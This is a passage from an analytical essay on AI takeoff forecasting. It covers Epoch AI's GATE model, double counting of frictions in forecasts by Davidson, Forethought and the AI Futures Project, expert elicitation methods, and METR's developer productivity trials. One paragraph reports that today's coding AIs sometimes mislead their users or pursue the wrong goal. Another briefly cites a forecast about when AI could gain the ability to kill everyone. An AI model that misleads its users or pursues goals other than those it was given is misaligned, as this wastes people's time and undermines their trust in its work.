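The third module deals with the external benefits of AI research. Companies capture only part of the value of their discoveries, because others can copy or build on them, so they do less research than would be best for society. To model this, the planner treats each research budget as if it were several times smaller. By default, research speeds up progress in proportion to spending raised to the power 0.14, so even a factor of ten makes the planner underestimate the resulting progress by only 28%.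 Epoch AI's descriptions are inconsistent about whether the module also lowers the actual returns to research. According to an appendix to the *GATE* paper, the model restores the true returns after the planner has made its choices, but Epoch AI says in its documentation that the module lowers the returns to society as well.

### What the modules changed

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) compared a default run with one that had all three modules switched on. They set the research factor to ten, gave even odds that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, and let no workers move between tasks.

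In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, and growth can exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. Growth above 30%, which economists often call explosive, requires automating roughly 50–70% of tasks. With the modules on, growth is 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks. That is about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

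Investment fell by less. In the default run, the planner spends 24% of world output on AI in 2025, or about $25 trillion. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner is worth a great deal. The research module on its own barely changed this spending. Adding investor uncertainty reduced it to about 15% of output, which is still about 80 times Epoch AI's $200 billion estimate of actual spending on compute in 2024.

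Both runs include the adjustment costs, so comparing them does not measure the effect of those costs. In Epoch AI's experience, the most influential inputs are the compute needed for full automation, the range over which automation rises, and the returns to hardware and software research. Its documentation still listed a full sensitivity analysis as future work in late November 2026.

The model's settings also weaken the friction from uncertainty. Once AI automates more than 30% of tasks, the planner knows that full automation is possible and stops limiting investment. By the time growth reaches 12%, at 40% automation, uncertainty affects growth only through the earlier underinvestment. A wider spread of possible limits on automation would have kept the planner cautious for longer.

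### Adding brakes until the results look right

Potlogea and Ho explain that they thought 23% growth in 2027 was extremely unlikely, so Epoch AI built the modules to add missing dynamics that might "tame" the model. They acknowledge that the more bottlenecks they add for this purpose, the more they may be forcing the model to give a result they already wanted, so they left the modules off by default.

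The objection is serious. If an economist is sure that growth can't exceed 5% and adds frictions until the model stays below that limit, the result only reflects what the economist already believed. The search for missing factors is also likely to be one-sided, because someone who starts with a result that seems too high will look for factors that slow growth and may never look for ones that speed it up. For example, Epoch AI added three modules that slow growth, while GATE still had no way for AI to speed up technological progress outside computing.

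Epoch AI's choice of frictions is easier to defend than the sizes it gave them. Potlogea and Ho stopped adding frictions while the model still produced growth far above normal, and the results led them to conclude that explosive growth could occur in more scenarios than they had thought. Economists had also studied each of these frictions long before GATE existed. However, Potlogea and Ho give no evidence for a research factor of ten or for even odds of a 30% limit.

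Leaving a friction out is not neutral either, because it sets the friction's size to zero. Forecasters can avoid most of the circularity by choosing the size from evidence independent of the model's output. For labour, the *GATE* paper cites research on large economic shocks, which typically finds substantial frictions when workers move between industries, occupations and regions. A module based on those estimates would be more persuasive than either extreme.

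Another approach is to fit the frictions to today's actual investment rather than to prior beliefs. Potlogea and Ho don't know why GATE's planner spends so much more than real investors. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, worry about the cost of robots, or be slow to believe in something so unusual. They also take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, though a sceptic could equally take it as evidence that the model lacks an important friction.

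A forecaster cannot tell from one year's investment which friction a model is missing. The model could be made to match today's spending by making investors more doubtful or by making compute more expensive to expand, but these changes lead to different forecasts. Doubt would fade as AI automated more work, and investment would then surge, whereas steeper adjustment costs would continue to slow growth throughout the takeoff.

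In its report on its 2025 work, Epoch AI (2026) said that further work on GATE would involve calibrating it with real-world data and fine-tuning it to give realistic predictions. Calibration can test the model, but tuning it for realism is more likely to bring back the original problem, since nobody has data on what a realistic AI takeoff looks like.

### What outside economists said

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub called GATE an impressive achievement and recommended publication in an economics journal. But he found some assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of running models controversial, and wanted a clearer rationale for the formula for capital. His main concern was that the model uses a single constant to describe how well human work and AI complement each other. An AI that starts out doing routine work for experienced staff might later manage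 or replace them, and Golub thought the model's qualitative predictions might not hold under such changes.

Golub also questioned whether the research module should only reduce research. AI research can create dangers that its developers don't pay for, such as biological hazards and political instability, so it isn't obvious that companies do too little of it. They might even overinvest for a while in markets where the winner takes nearly everything. The module cannot represent either possibility. He recommended studying how taxes and subsidies on investment would change the growth paths.

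Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were more sceptical in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast on the economics of AI. Both gave growth above 20% in 2027 about a one-in-a-thousand chance, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Fradkin said AI could not speed up housing, clinical trials or political disputes within two years. Benzell argued that even if AI could do any office job tomorrow, automating physical work would require new equipment that nobody could build in time.

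With the most pessimistic settings GATE permitted, Benzell still got 10% growth in 2030. He thought a useful planning tool should allow for no takeoff at all. The modules are therefore a less reassuring test of robustness, since a result can hold under every available setting only because the range of settings is too narrow. Users can cap automation below 100% in GATE, but Epoch AI says that results up to the cap remain similar as long as the cap is high enough.

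He also suggested dividing the training compute by five, because five leading companies duplicate one another's work, although he suspected this might delay things by only a year. The effect also seems fairly modest based on GATE's own numbers, with a fivefold cut in training compute lowering the automated share by about 11 percentage points while automation is rising.

Fradkin concluded that GATE is best seen as a bridge between technologists and economists. Benzell agreed that it had this value but considered it a poor tool for prediction.

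### What GATE leaves out

The *GATE* paper lists several factors, omitted from its model, that would slow the takeoff. The model has no limits on training data, no laws that reserve work for licensed professionals and no separate constraint on electricity. It also treats AI as a perfect substitute for people in every task, without requiring robots for physical work.

GATE also leaves out factors that would speed growth up. It holds general productivity constant, so AI never invents anything that makes ordinary factories or farms more efficient. It also makes a software intelligence explosion practically impossible. Potlogea and Ho say one would require the whole economy to grow by something like 1,000% a year, whereas in most accounts software improves rapidly without much change in economic growth. Forecasters therefore can't use GATE to check results like Davidson and Houlden's.

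Potlogea and Ho note that critics find the model both too aggressive and too conservative, and recommend optimism about growth with only moderate confidence. Criticism from both sides is a good reason for wide uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the errors cancel. The omitted factors that slow growth could differ greatly in size from those that speed it up, and could act at different times. For example, a shortage of robots could delay growth for years before AI inventions had much effect.

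Epoch AI says GATE's results are conditional forecasts, not its own expectations. It considers the model most useful for understanding general patterns and warns that results are likely to be poor close to and after full automation. Epoch AI gave the same advice when it announced GATE, citing the planner's immediate jump in AI spending as one unrealistic prediction.

### Newer models

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's documentation still described the 2025 model with its original default values, and Epoch's published plans for 2026 did not include a new version. Other economists have since modelled some related frictions.

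*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes an automation cost that rises more than proportionately as firms automate more, and a parameter for how much existing capital automation makes obsolete. GATE leaves out this obsolescence, although replacing human workers could make many of today's buildings and machines useless. In one of the paper's cases, with a high automation cost and little obsolescence, firms still choose to automate, and output, consumption and the capital stock all rise. But the paper's results compare long-run states with and without automation, so they can't show how much either friction would slow the transition.

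*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) includes data as an input, which GATE does not. In a simplified version of its model, accumulating either data or capital alone produces finite growth. When both accumulate, each makes the other more valuable, and output becomes infinite in finite time. Epoch AI lists the lack of data among the reasons GATE may be too optimistic about automation. The paper's result suggests that modelling data explicitly could make the forecast either less or more optimistic, depending on whether data run short or accumulate as AI does more of the work.

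## Counting the same friction twice

Forecasters fit many parameters of takeoff models to past data. Past researchers had to wait for training runs and compete for chips, so the measured rate of progress already reflects those frictions. A forecaster who lowers the rate to account for the same frictions counts them twice.

### The size of the error

Suppose that progress would run at rate g without a certain friction, and that the friction removes a fraction f of it. The data then show

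observed rate = g × (1 − f)

A model fitted to these data needs no correction as long as the friction stays the same size. If the forecaster mistakes the observed rate for the frictionless one and applies the discount again, the result is

forecast rate = g × (1 − f)²

If f is 30%, progress runs at 70% of g in reality but 49% in the forecast. A takeoff that should last ten months therefore lasts just over fourteen in the forecast. Double counting a 5% friction adds only about two weeks to the same takeoff, while double counting a 50% friction doubles its length. Small frictions also add up, and double counting six separate 10% frictions makes the takeoff almost 90% too long.

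Counting a shortage of compute twice can produce a very large error. In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden use a simple economic formula as one way to estimate how much full automation would speed up software research. With 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, it gives a speed-up of about 15. The formula already allows for fixed compute, because a 1% increase in labour raises research input by only 0.5%. If labour alone determined research input, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 230, so limited compute has already removed more than nine-tenths of the gain. A forecaster who cut the 15 by the same proportion again would get a speed-up of about 1, which implies that 900 times as much labour would not speed up research at all.

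### Why past data can understate a friction

Past data contain a friction only at its past size. If it removed a fraction f₀ of progress when the data were collected and will remove f₁ during the takeoff, the right correction is

forecast rate = observed rate × (1 − f₁) / (1 − f₀)

If f₁ equals f₀, the observed rate needs no correction. If f₀ is zero, the friction is new and the full discount applies. In all other cases, the forecaster should correct only for the change from f₀ to f₁.

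Delays of fixed length change the most. In a twelve-month research cycle, one month might go to a training run that can't be sped up. If the other eleven months of work speed up tenfold, they take 1.1 months and the cycle takes 2.1. Dividing the whole cycle by ten gives 1.2 months, which wrongly shortens the training run. Adding a month to correct this gives 2.2, which counts a tenth of the training month twice. The table repeats the calculation for other speed-ups, with cycle lengths in months.

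| Speed-up of other work | Training speeds up too | Training still takes a month | A month added on top | Training's true share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 13 | 8% |
| 3 times | 4 | 4.7 | 5 | 21% |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 48% |
| 100 times | 0.12 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 90% |

At a tenfold speed-up, a friction that used to take up 8% of the cycle takes up nearly half. Leaving it out makes the cycle 43% too short, while adding the whole month makes it only 5% too long. Double counting a fixed delay in a fast takeoff is therefore a much smaller mistake than assuming that the historical trend already accounts for it. But the trend does account for a friction that always removes the same share of progress, so discounting for it again is as harmful in a fast takeoff as in a slow one.

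A forecaster can also count a friction twice and still allow too little for it. Because training took 8% of the cycle in the past, they might cut the speed of the accelerated cycle by 8%. That gives a cycle of 1.3 months, far short of 2.1.

If developers halved the training run to two weeks, the cycle would take 1.6 months.

Prices can also include frictions. GATE adds the cost of expanding quickly to the resale price of chips, which may already include a scarcity premium. If that premium is 20%, GATE counts that part of the scarcity twice. Expanding the stock of compute by 50% in a year multiplies the resale price by 3.75 in GATE, but without the double counting the multiple would be about 3.1.

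### Deployment delays inside a definition

A friction can also enter a model through the wording of its milestones. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task only if the necessary preparation would be profitable and take no more than a year. Both conditions apply at the 20% and 100% milestones.

This limit shortens the takeoff. An early AI might be able to do 20% of tasks, but only after companies had spent three years rearranging their work around it. By Davidson's definition, takeoff does not start with that AI. It starts later, when AI can do 20% of tasks with less than a year of preparation, and by then AI is closer to full automation.

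In his Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson guesses that training AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can readily perform 20% of them. He gives the practical difficulty of automating parts of jobs as a reason to choose a smaller gap than he otherwise would have. If this difficulty reduced the gap by a factor of ten, it would shorten takeoff by about two years in his simplest calculation, where effective compute grows about tenfold every two years without any help from AI. A forecaster who lengthened the takeoff estimate because companies adopt weak AI slowly would be correcting for this effect in the wrong direction.

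Davidson nevertheless makes his final takeoff estimates about 30% longer, partly because of delays in deploying AI within AI research. This adjustment is mostly not double counting, because his definition determines how capable AI must be to reach each milestone but does not cover how these delays slow progress along the way. His model assumes that AI starts to speed up research as soon as it is capable of doing so. In practice that help would arrive later, and progress would be slower in the meantime.

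The effect of deployment delays also depends on whether the milestones describe what AI can do or what it has done. Suppose AI becomes able to automate 20% of tasks in 2030 and all tasks in 2034, and companies need three years to adopt the early systems but one year to adopt the later ones. The time between milestones is then four years if both describe capabilities, two years (2033 to 2035) if both describe economic effects, and one year (2033 to 2034) if the first describes an economic effect and the second a capability.

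Davidson expects delays to matter a lot for intervals of this last type. He thinks the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the world economy and AI being able to kill everyone if it wanted to will be many years shorter than his model predicts, and that AI could even gain this ability first. Applying a general rule that frictions slow takeoff would wrongly lengthen this interval.

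### The same evidence used twice

A modeler can also count the same evidence twice. Davidson noticed this risk when he ran his model with randomly drawn parameters. Some combinations implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development, which was plainly false in 2023, so Open Philanthropy's simulation drew new values until they no longer implied this. But it never redrew the amount of compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson took that distribution from Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting report, which had already adjusted it because such AI did not seem close. He writes that redrawing it "would double-count this update".

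Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds between low and high training requirements, and AI's limited abilities are four times as likely if the requirements are high as if they are low. Counting this evidence once raises the probability of high requirements to 80%. Counting it twice raises that probability to 94%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new.

Davidson still used the evidence that AI was weak in 2023 to revise the other parameters, which Bio Anchors had not adjusted. Low training requirements are consistent with that weakness only if the gap between 20% and full automation is narrow. Redrawing the other parameters lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and shortened the median takeoff from about five years to four. This is a sensible way to avoid the double count if Cotra's adjustment was about the right size.

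### Frictions in the trend of AI assistance

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. One of the project's methods extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding. Today's AIs sometimes mislead their users or pursue the wrong goal, and engineers lose time checking the AIs' work.

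In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, wrote that such problems with alignment and with AI's judgement of what is true might become the main obstacle to the milestone. He added that the uplift trend should already include these problems, because they have been reducing uplift, so a separate discount would count them twice. But he thought the trend could slow once alignment becomes the limiting factor, if technical skill can't make up for poor alignment and alignment improves more slowly.

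A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose useful work depends equally on skill and reliability, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Both start at 1, and skill doubles every five months while reliability doubles every ten. Useful work at first doubles about every seven months. Extrapolating that trend gives 64-fold growth in 40 months, but useful work grows only 30-fold, because by then its growth depends almost entirely on reliability. The early trend included the slow progress in reliability at only half weight.

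Halstead does not say how likely this is, and we can't tell in advance from the uplift trend alone. It would be a warning sign if AI kept improving quickly on technical tests while uplift grew more slowly. Until something like that appears, there is little basis for discounting the current trend separately for alignment, but the possibility is a good reason to give late arrival dates more probability.

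The AI Futures Project also found a double count that made its forecasts too fast. It had assumed that AI research was progressing at the rate people would have achieved without AI help. That was roughly true when AI assistance was negligible, but became less so as the assistance improved. The group therefore underestimated how much effective compute had recently grown, so when it used recent progress to estimate how much capability each increase in effective compute brings, its estimate was too high.

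For example, suppose AI gains ten points a year on some test. People alone would have doubled effective compute four times in that year, but with AI's help they doubled it five times, so the true gain is two points per doubling. A model based on four doublings gives two and a half points per doubling. When this is multiplied by the five doublings that occurred, the predicted gain is twelve and a half points a year. This counts AI's contribution twice, because the ten points already included it. The group corrected this in August 2026.

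### What an estimate of r already includes

Estimates of r, the returns to research, raise the same issue, and whether a forecaster adjusts r can decide whether the model predicts accelerating progress. AI researchers have always had less compute than they wanted, so any r estimated from their record already reflects a shortage of compute. A forecaster who lowers r merely because compute is scarce counts that shortage twice. But researchers' compute was also growing quickly, whereas models of a software intelligence explosion hold it constant, and that difference does justify lowering r. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson lower their range for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to allow for constant hardware.

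The size of the correction depends on which inputs the original estimate counted. Suppose software doubled four times while research labour doubled twice and compute doubled four times, with labour and compute mattering equally. An estimate that counts only labour gives an r of 4/2, or 2. If the estimate counts both inputs, the combined input doubled three times, so the returns to it are 4/3. If compute is then held constant, doubling labour raises the combined input by only half a doubling, and r falls to about 0.67. An r of 2 implies accelerating progress, while 0.67 implies a slowdown. A forecaster who starts from 2 still has to correct for constant compute, but the 0.67 estimate already includes that correction.

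Double counting isn't always easy to detect in published estimates. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, empirical work on a software intelligence explosion has used flawed data and models, and the lack of strong evidence is the main reason experts disagree.

Whether to lower r also depends on which experiments drive progress. Davidson pointed out in his Forethought note that experiments close in size to the largest training runs have grown scarcer. If progress relies on those experiments, past data already reflect this worsening shortage, and holding compute constant would not make it worsen any faster. The case for lowering r rests on smaller experiments, which researchers could run in growing numbers in the past.

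Another correction is for algorithms that work only, or work better, at larger scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that much of the measured gain in software efficiency might come from scaling up a handful of such algorithms, and that some earlier analyses of a software explosion ignore them. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought estimate already corrects for them. Epoch AI had found that the efficiency of image recognition doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied r by 9/16, which lowered it from 3 to 1.7. They note that this may lower r slightly too much, since the hardware needed for a fixed level of performance shrinks over time, and progress on a fixed amount of hardware might be a little faster.

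A reader persuaded by Epoch AI might decide to halve r for this reason. The halving should replace Davidson and Houlden's factor of 9/16. Starting from 3, it gives 1.5, and their later allowance for software becoming harder to improve lowers that to about 1.05. Halving their final figure of 1.2, which already includes the 9/16 factor, would count the scale problem twice and give 0.6. In their model, each doubling of software would take 99% as long as the last if r were about 1.05, compared with 115% if r were 0.6.

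### Discounts that outlast their causes

Many forecasters apply one general discount for everything their model omits. If someone later adds one of those frictions to the model without lowering the discount, the friction is counted twice. Suppose a forecaster cuts the rate of progress by 20% for retraining, then cuts what remains by 15% for data shortages and by a further 12% for unknown problems, for a total discount of 40%. Once a new version of the model includes retraining, the discount should fall to about 25%. If it stays at 40%, the forecast takeoff will be 25% too long. If the forecaster drops the discount altogether because the model now includes frictions, the takeoff will be 25% too short.

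This problem has arisen in practice since the AI Futures Project started simulating the leading AI model's training run. Anyone who still adds time to the project's forecasts for retraining would now be counting that delay twice. Eli Lifland lengthens his forecast by less than he did with the group's previous forecasting model, because he considers the new one better tested.

Davidson and Houlden handled a similar change well in a variant of their Forethought model. The main version starts at full automation, so it lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 to account for progress made before then. The variant starts earlier and simulates the run-up, with AI's contribution growing over five years. Because r now falls during the simulation, they reset its starting value to 1.7. They also moved the ceiling on software from eleven to fourteen orders of magnitude away.

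If Davidson and Houlden had kept the starting value of r at 1.2, the gradual run-up would have lowered it a second time. In the median case, r would have fallen to about 0.94 after the first thousandfold improvement in software, so progress would have been losing its ability to accelerate by the time AI took over the research. With a starting value of 1.7, r is still about 1.34 at that point, slightly higher than the 1.2 in the main version. This may help explain why the variant gives a 32% chance of ten years' progress in one year, compared with 17% without the gradual run-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to their more aggressive parameter values.

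### Three questions to ask about each friction

A friction needs no correction if it was present when the data were collected and shrinks in proportion as other work speeds up. If it was present but still takes as long as before, it needs a correction for its growing share of the total time. If it was absent, it needs a full correction, unless a definition in the forecast already includes it.

| Friction | In the past data? | Shrinks as work speeds up? | In a definition? | Correction |
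|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Yes | Only if developers shorten runs | No | For its larger share of each cycle |
| Limited compute for experiments | Yes, but compute was growing | Partly, as experiments become more efficient | No | For the end of growth in compute |
| Reorganising work around AI, in Davidson's 2023 model | Partly | Probably | Yes, up to a year | For later help with research |
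| Poorly aligned coding AI | Yes | Unknown | No | None, unless it starts to limit uplift |
| Government-ordered pause | No | No | Depends on the forecast | A separate probability, if the forecast allows for pauses |

Readers of the AI Futures Project's forecasts used to be unable to tell whether to adjust them for possible government pauses. The project's documentation implied that the forecasts already allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. In August 2026 the group settled on forecasting what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who wants an unconditional forecast now has to factor in the chance of a pause.

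Sometimes nobody knows how much of a friction the past data already contain. The formula for a changing friction still gives limits, provided the friction has not become weaker. If the friction will remove 30% of progress during the takeoff, the forecaster should multiply the observed rate by a number between 0.7, if the data contain none of the friction, and 1, if they contain all of it. Running the model at both limits shows whether the uncertainty matters. A takeoff that would take ten months at the observed rate would take just over fourteen at 0.7 times that rate.

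## Asking experts how large the frictions are

When forecasters can't determine the size of a friction from past data, they can ask people who work with it. Davidson and Houlden, for example, based their range for the initial speed-up from full automation partly on interviews with five AI researchers. The resulting estimates depend heavily on how the forecaster words the questions and combines the answers. Nuclear engineers, volcanologists and others who need numbers for rare events use structured elicitation, a set of procedures for turning experts' opinions into probability distributions.

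The organizer first splits the friction into questions that each have one definite answer, such as "If your team had a tenth of its present compute, how long would a month's work take?" "How much will a shortage of compute slow a takeoff?" is too vague, because each expert would imagine a different company with a different number of chips. Each expert then gives percentiles. An expert who gives five weeks as the 5th percentile and six months as the 95th thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies between them. Organizers often ask for the extremes before the median, because people who start from a best guess tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The experts then see what their answers imply, such as the chance of a slowdown by more than a factor of three, and can revise their answers.

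Protocols differ mainly in how they combine the answers. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts also answer test questions whose answers the organizer knows or will soon learn. If an expert does well on these, their answers to the real questions get more weight.

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts write down private judgements, discuss them with a facilitator, and agree on the distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion could reasonably hold. The method uses no test scores. The discussion brings out the reasons behind the experts' numbers, but a confident speaker can sway the group.

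The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also includes a discussion but doesn't require agreement. Experts research the question, give a private estimate, see everyone's anonymized estimates, and discuss them. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the organizer averages these.

### Two experts and ten test questions

Suppose two experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for ten test questions. The table counts where the true answers fall.

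| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration, on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 96% |
| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 | 2 | 4% |

Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It comes from the statistic

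2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, and sᵢ and pᵢ are the observed and expected shares in each of the four bins. The organizer compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score, invented here, rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration can get no weight at all.

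Now the organizer asks how long a company will need to retrain a frontier model once AI does the research. A's percentiles are 12, 40 and 130 days, and B's are 8, 15 and 29. A therefore puts the chance that retraining takes more than 30 days at about 66%, and B puts it at about 4%. Weighting the two experts equally gives 35%, while Cooke's weights give a little over 63%.

Ten questions are too few for such a strong conclusion. If B's ranges had contained two more of the true answers, one at each end, B would have had a calibration score of 0.31 and a weight of 48%. The combined probability would then have been about 36%.

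In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weights on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. They calculated the weights from 80% of each study's test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration with information. Equal weights were better calibrated, but performance weights scored higher on the combined measure because they produced much narrower distributions. A forecaster worried mainly about overconfidence about takeoff could therefore reasonably prefer equal weights.

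### Five researchers on full automation

Davidson and Houlden's estimate draws on interviews conducted for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, interviewers asked each of five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine the 900-fold increase in research labour that Davidson and Houlden later assumed, but with compute still growing at its recent rate. The interviews used neither test questions nor percentiles.

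The interviewers asked how much faster a past project would have gone, how much faster AI would progress overall, and how much each of several causes would contribute. The last column of the table shows the product of the answers for four causes: no bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments and better allocation of resources.

| Researcher | A past project | Overall, shortest period given | Overall, ten years of progress | Four causes multiplied |
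|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2–2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 | No answer | Partly in words |
| 3 | 8–11 or more | 20 | No answer | 400–20,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5–3.3 | Partly in words |
| 5 | No answer | 3 | 5–10 | 1.4–1.5 |

The overall speed-ups for the shortest periods have a geometric mean of 5, a median of 3.3 and an arithmetic mean of 7.6, so the choice of average matters a good deal. Without the third researcher, the geometric mean falls to 3.5.

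The researchers also disagreed about the shape of the takeoff, which the average doesn't show. The fourth researcher expected three years of progress to take about four months, but ten years of progress to take three or four years. The pace of progress would therefore jump tenfold and then slow to about twice today's. The fifth expected three years of progress in the first year and the next seven within another year at most. In a takeoff model, the fourth researcher's answer corresponds to a feedback loop that fades, and the fifth's to one that accelerates.

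*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the research supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that multiplying each researcher's answers by cause gives a geometric mean of 14, compared with an average of 5 when the researchers were asked directly. The third researcher probably explains most of the gap. The middle of that researcher's ranges comes to about 2,800. If that figure went into the average, the other four researchers average a little under 4 by cause, close to their direct average of 3.5. The fifth researcher's causes multiply to less than that researcher's direct answer.

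Multiplying the estimates for different causes is also questionable. Most of these answers describe how much faster experiments would finish, not how much faster AI would improve. The causes also overlap. One researcher pointed out that "bugs" could include experiments that set out to answer a misguided question, and better design would prevent those too. If such experiments waste half of all compute, someone might credit eliminating bugs and improving design with a twofold gain each, but doing both would still only double the output.

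Kokotajlo and Lifland ran into the same problem with their own guesses. The gains they listed from superhuman AI researchers multiplied to a speed-up of 417, which they thought was too high. They settled on 25, relying on two other methods that gave 26 and 24. Breaking a question into parts can help experts think, but they need to see the implied total and reconsider it, a step the interview script did not include.

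In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden doubled both averages, to 10 and 28, because they attribute half of recent progress to software. Doubling slightly overstates the gain for the direct answers, because compute still contributes its usual half in the interview scenario. An overall speed-up of X therefore requires software to progress 2X − 1 times as fast. Converting each researcher's answer this way gives a geometric mean of 8.4. Davidson and Houlden's final median is 8, although they deliberately chose a cautious figure.

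### Working with a tenth of the compute

Researchers can also estimate how much a shortage of compute would slow them down. According to Davidson and Houlden, the AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute, which implies a 21-fold speed-up from full automation.

The evidence is weaker than that suggests. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the figure comes from an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, whose answers ranged from 0.2 to 1 times the current speed, with a median of 0.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that work at frontier companies depends more on compute, so they used 0.4 instead and extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, and would therefore progress about seven times as fast as today (30 × 0.22).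 Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would triple this, which gives 21.

The figure of 21 therefore depends on researchers working 40% as fast, not 40% more slowly. With the poll's actual median, the same method gives about 42. Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustment is sensible, but it halves the result and is based on their own judgement.

The same six people also estimated how much ten times more compute would help, and their median answer was a speed-up of only 1.18 times. If each percentage change in compute had the same percentage effect on progress, a researcher who slows to 0.6 times their usual speed with a tenth of the compute should reach about 1.7 times that speed with ten times as much. The lower estimate could be a reasonable judgement that returns diminish, since extra chips help little once researchers lack the time to use them.

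The two answers together give an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Economists' usual formula for such trade-offs fits both medians if the elasticity is about 0.63 and compute has a weight of about 12%. Unlimited labour could then speed up research about 38-fold. At a similar elasticity but with equal weights on labour and compute, the ceiling would be only about threefold. In a separate Twitter poll, 185 people put the gain from ten times more compute at 1.2 to 2, mostly towards the high end. A gain of 1.7, with the Slack poll's 0.6, would imply an elasticity of 1 and no ceiling. These polls are far too small and informal to settle the elasticity, but a proper elicitation should ask the same experts about both more and less compute.

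### Self-reports and measurements

AI researchers who estimate the effects of full automation are judging something they have never seen. People also misjudge the AI tools they use every day. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, ran a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had saved them time and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates a more robust lesson than the slowdown.

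In a follow-up from August 2025, METR paid 57 developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for newcomers, though neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR (2026) thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to join and 30–50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of about 20% using values deliberately chosen to favour large gains.

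Surveys of AI company staff have produced much higher figures.

| Evidence | Period | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with 16 developers | February–June 2025 | Speed on their own tasks | 0.84 times |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | From August 2025 | Speed on their own tasks | 1.2 times |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | From August 2025 | Speed on their own tasks | 1.04 times |
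| Survey of 132 Anthropic staff | August 2025 | Self-reported productivity | 1.5 times |
| Survey of 349 technical workers | February–April 2026 | Self-reported value of work | 1.4–2 times |
| Same survey | February–April 2026 | Self-reported speed | 3 times |
| Survey of 130 Anthropic staff | March 2026 | Self-reported output | 4 times |
| Outside assessment of Anthropic | August–October 2026 | Pace of model improvement | About 2 times |

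The August 2025 figure for Anthropic comes from The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. The 2026 figure is for Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes the true gain is somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

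In its survey of 349 workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value people produced with AI and, separately, how much longer their tasks would have taken without it. The two answers can differ widely, so the wording of the question matters. Suppose AI cuts a researcher's core work from 40 hours a week to 20, and more core work has to wait for experiments to finish. The researcher spends the other 20 hours on dashboards that would have taken 100 hours without AI but are worth only as much as ten hours of core work done without AI. The week's tasks would have taken 140 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3.5, but the value produced has risen by only a quarter.

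Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be representative. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff.

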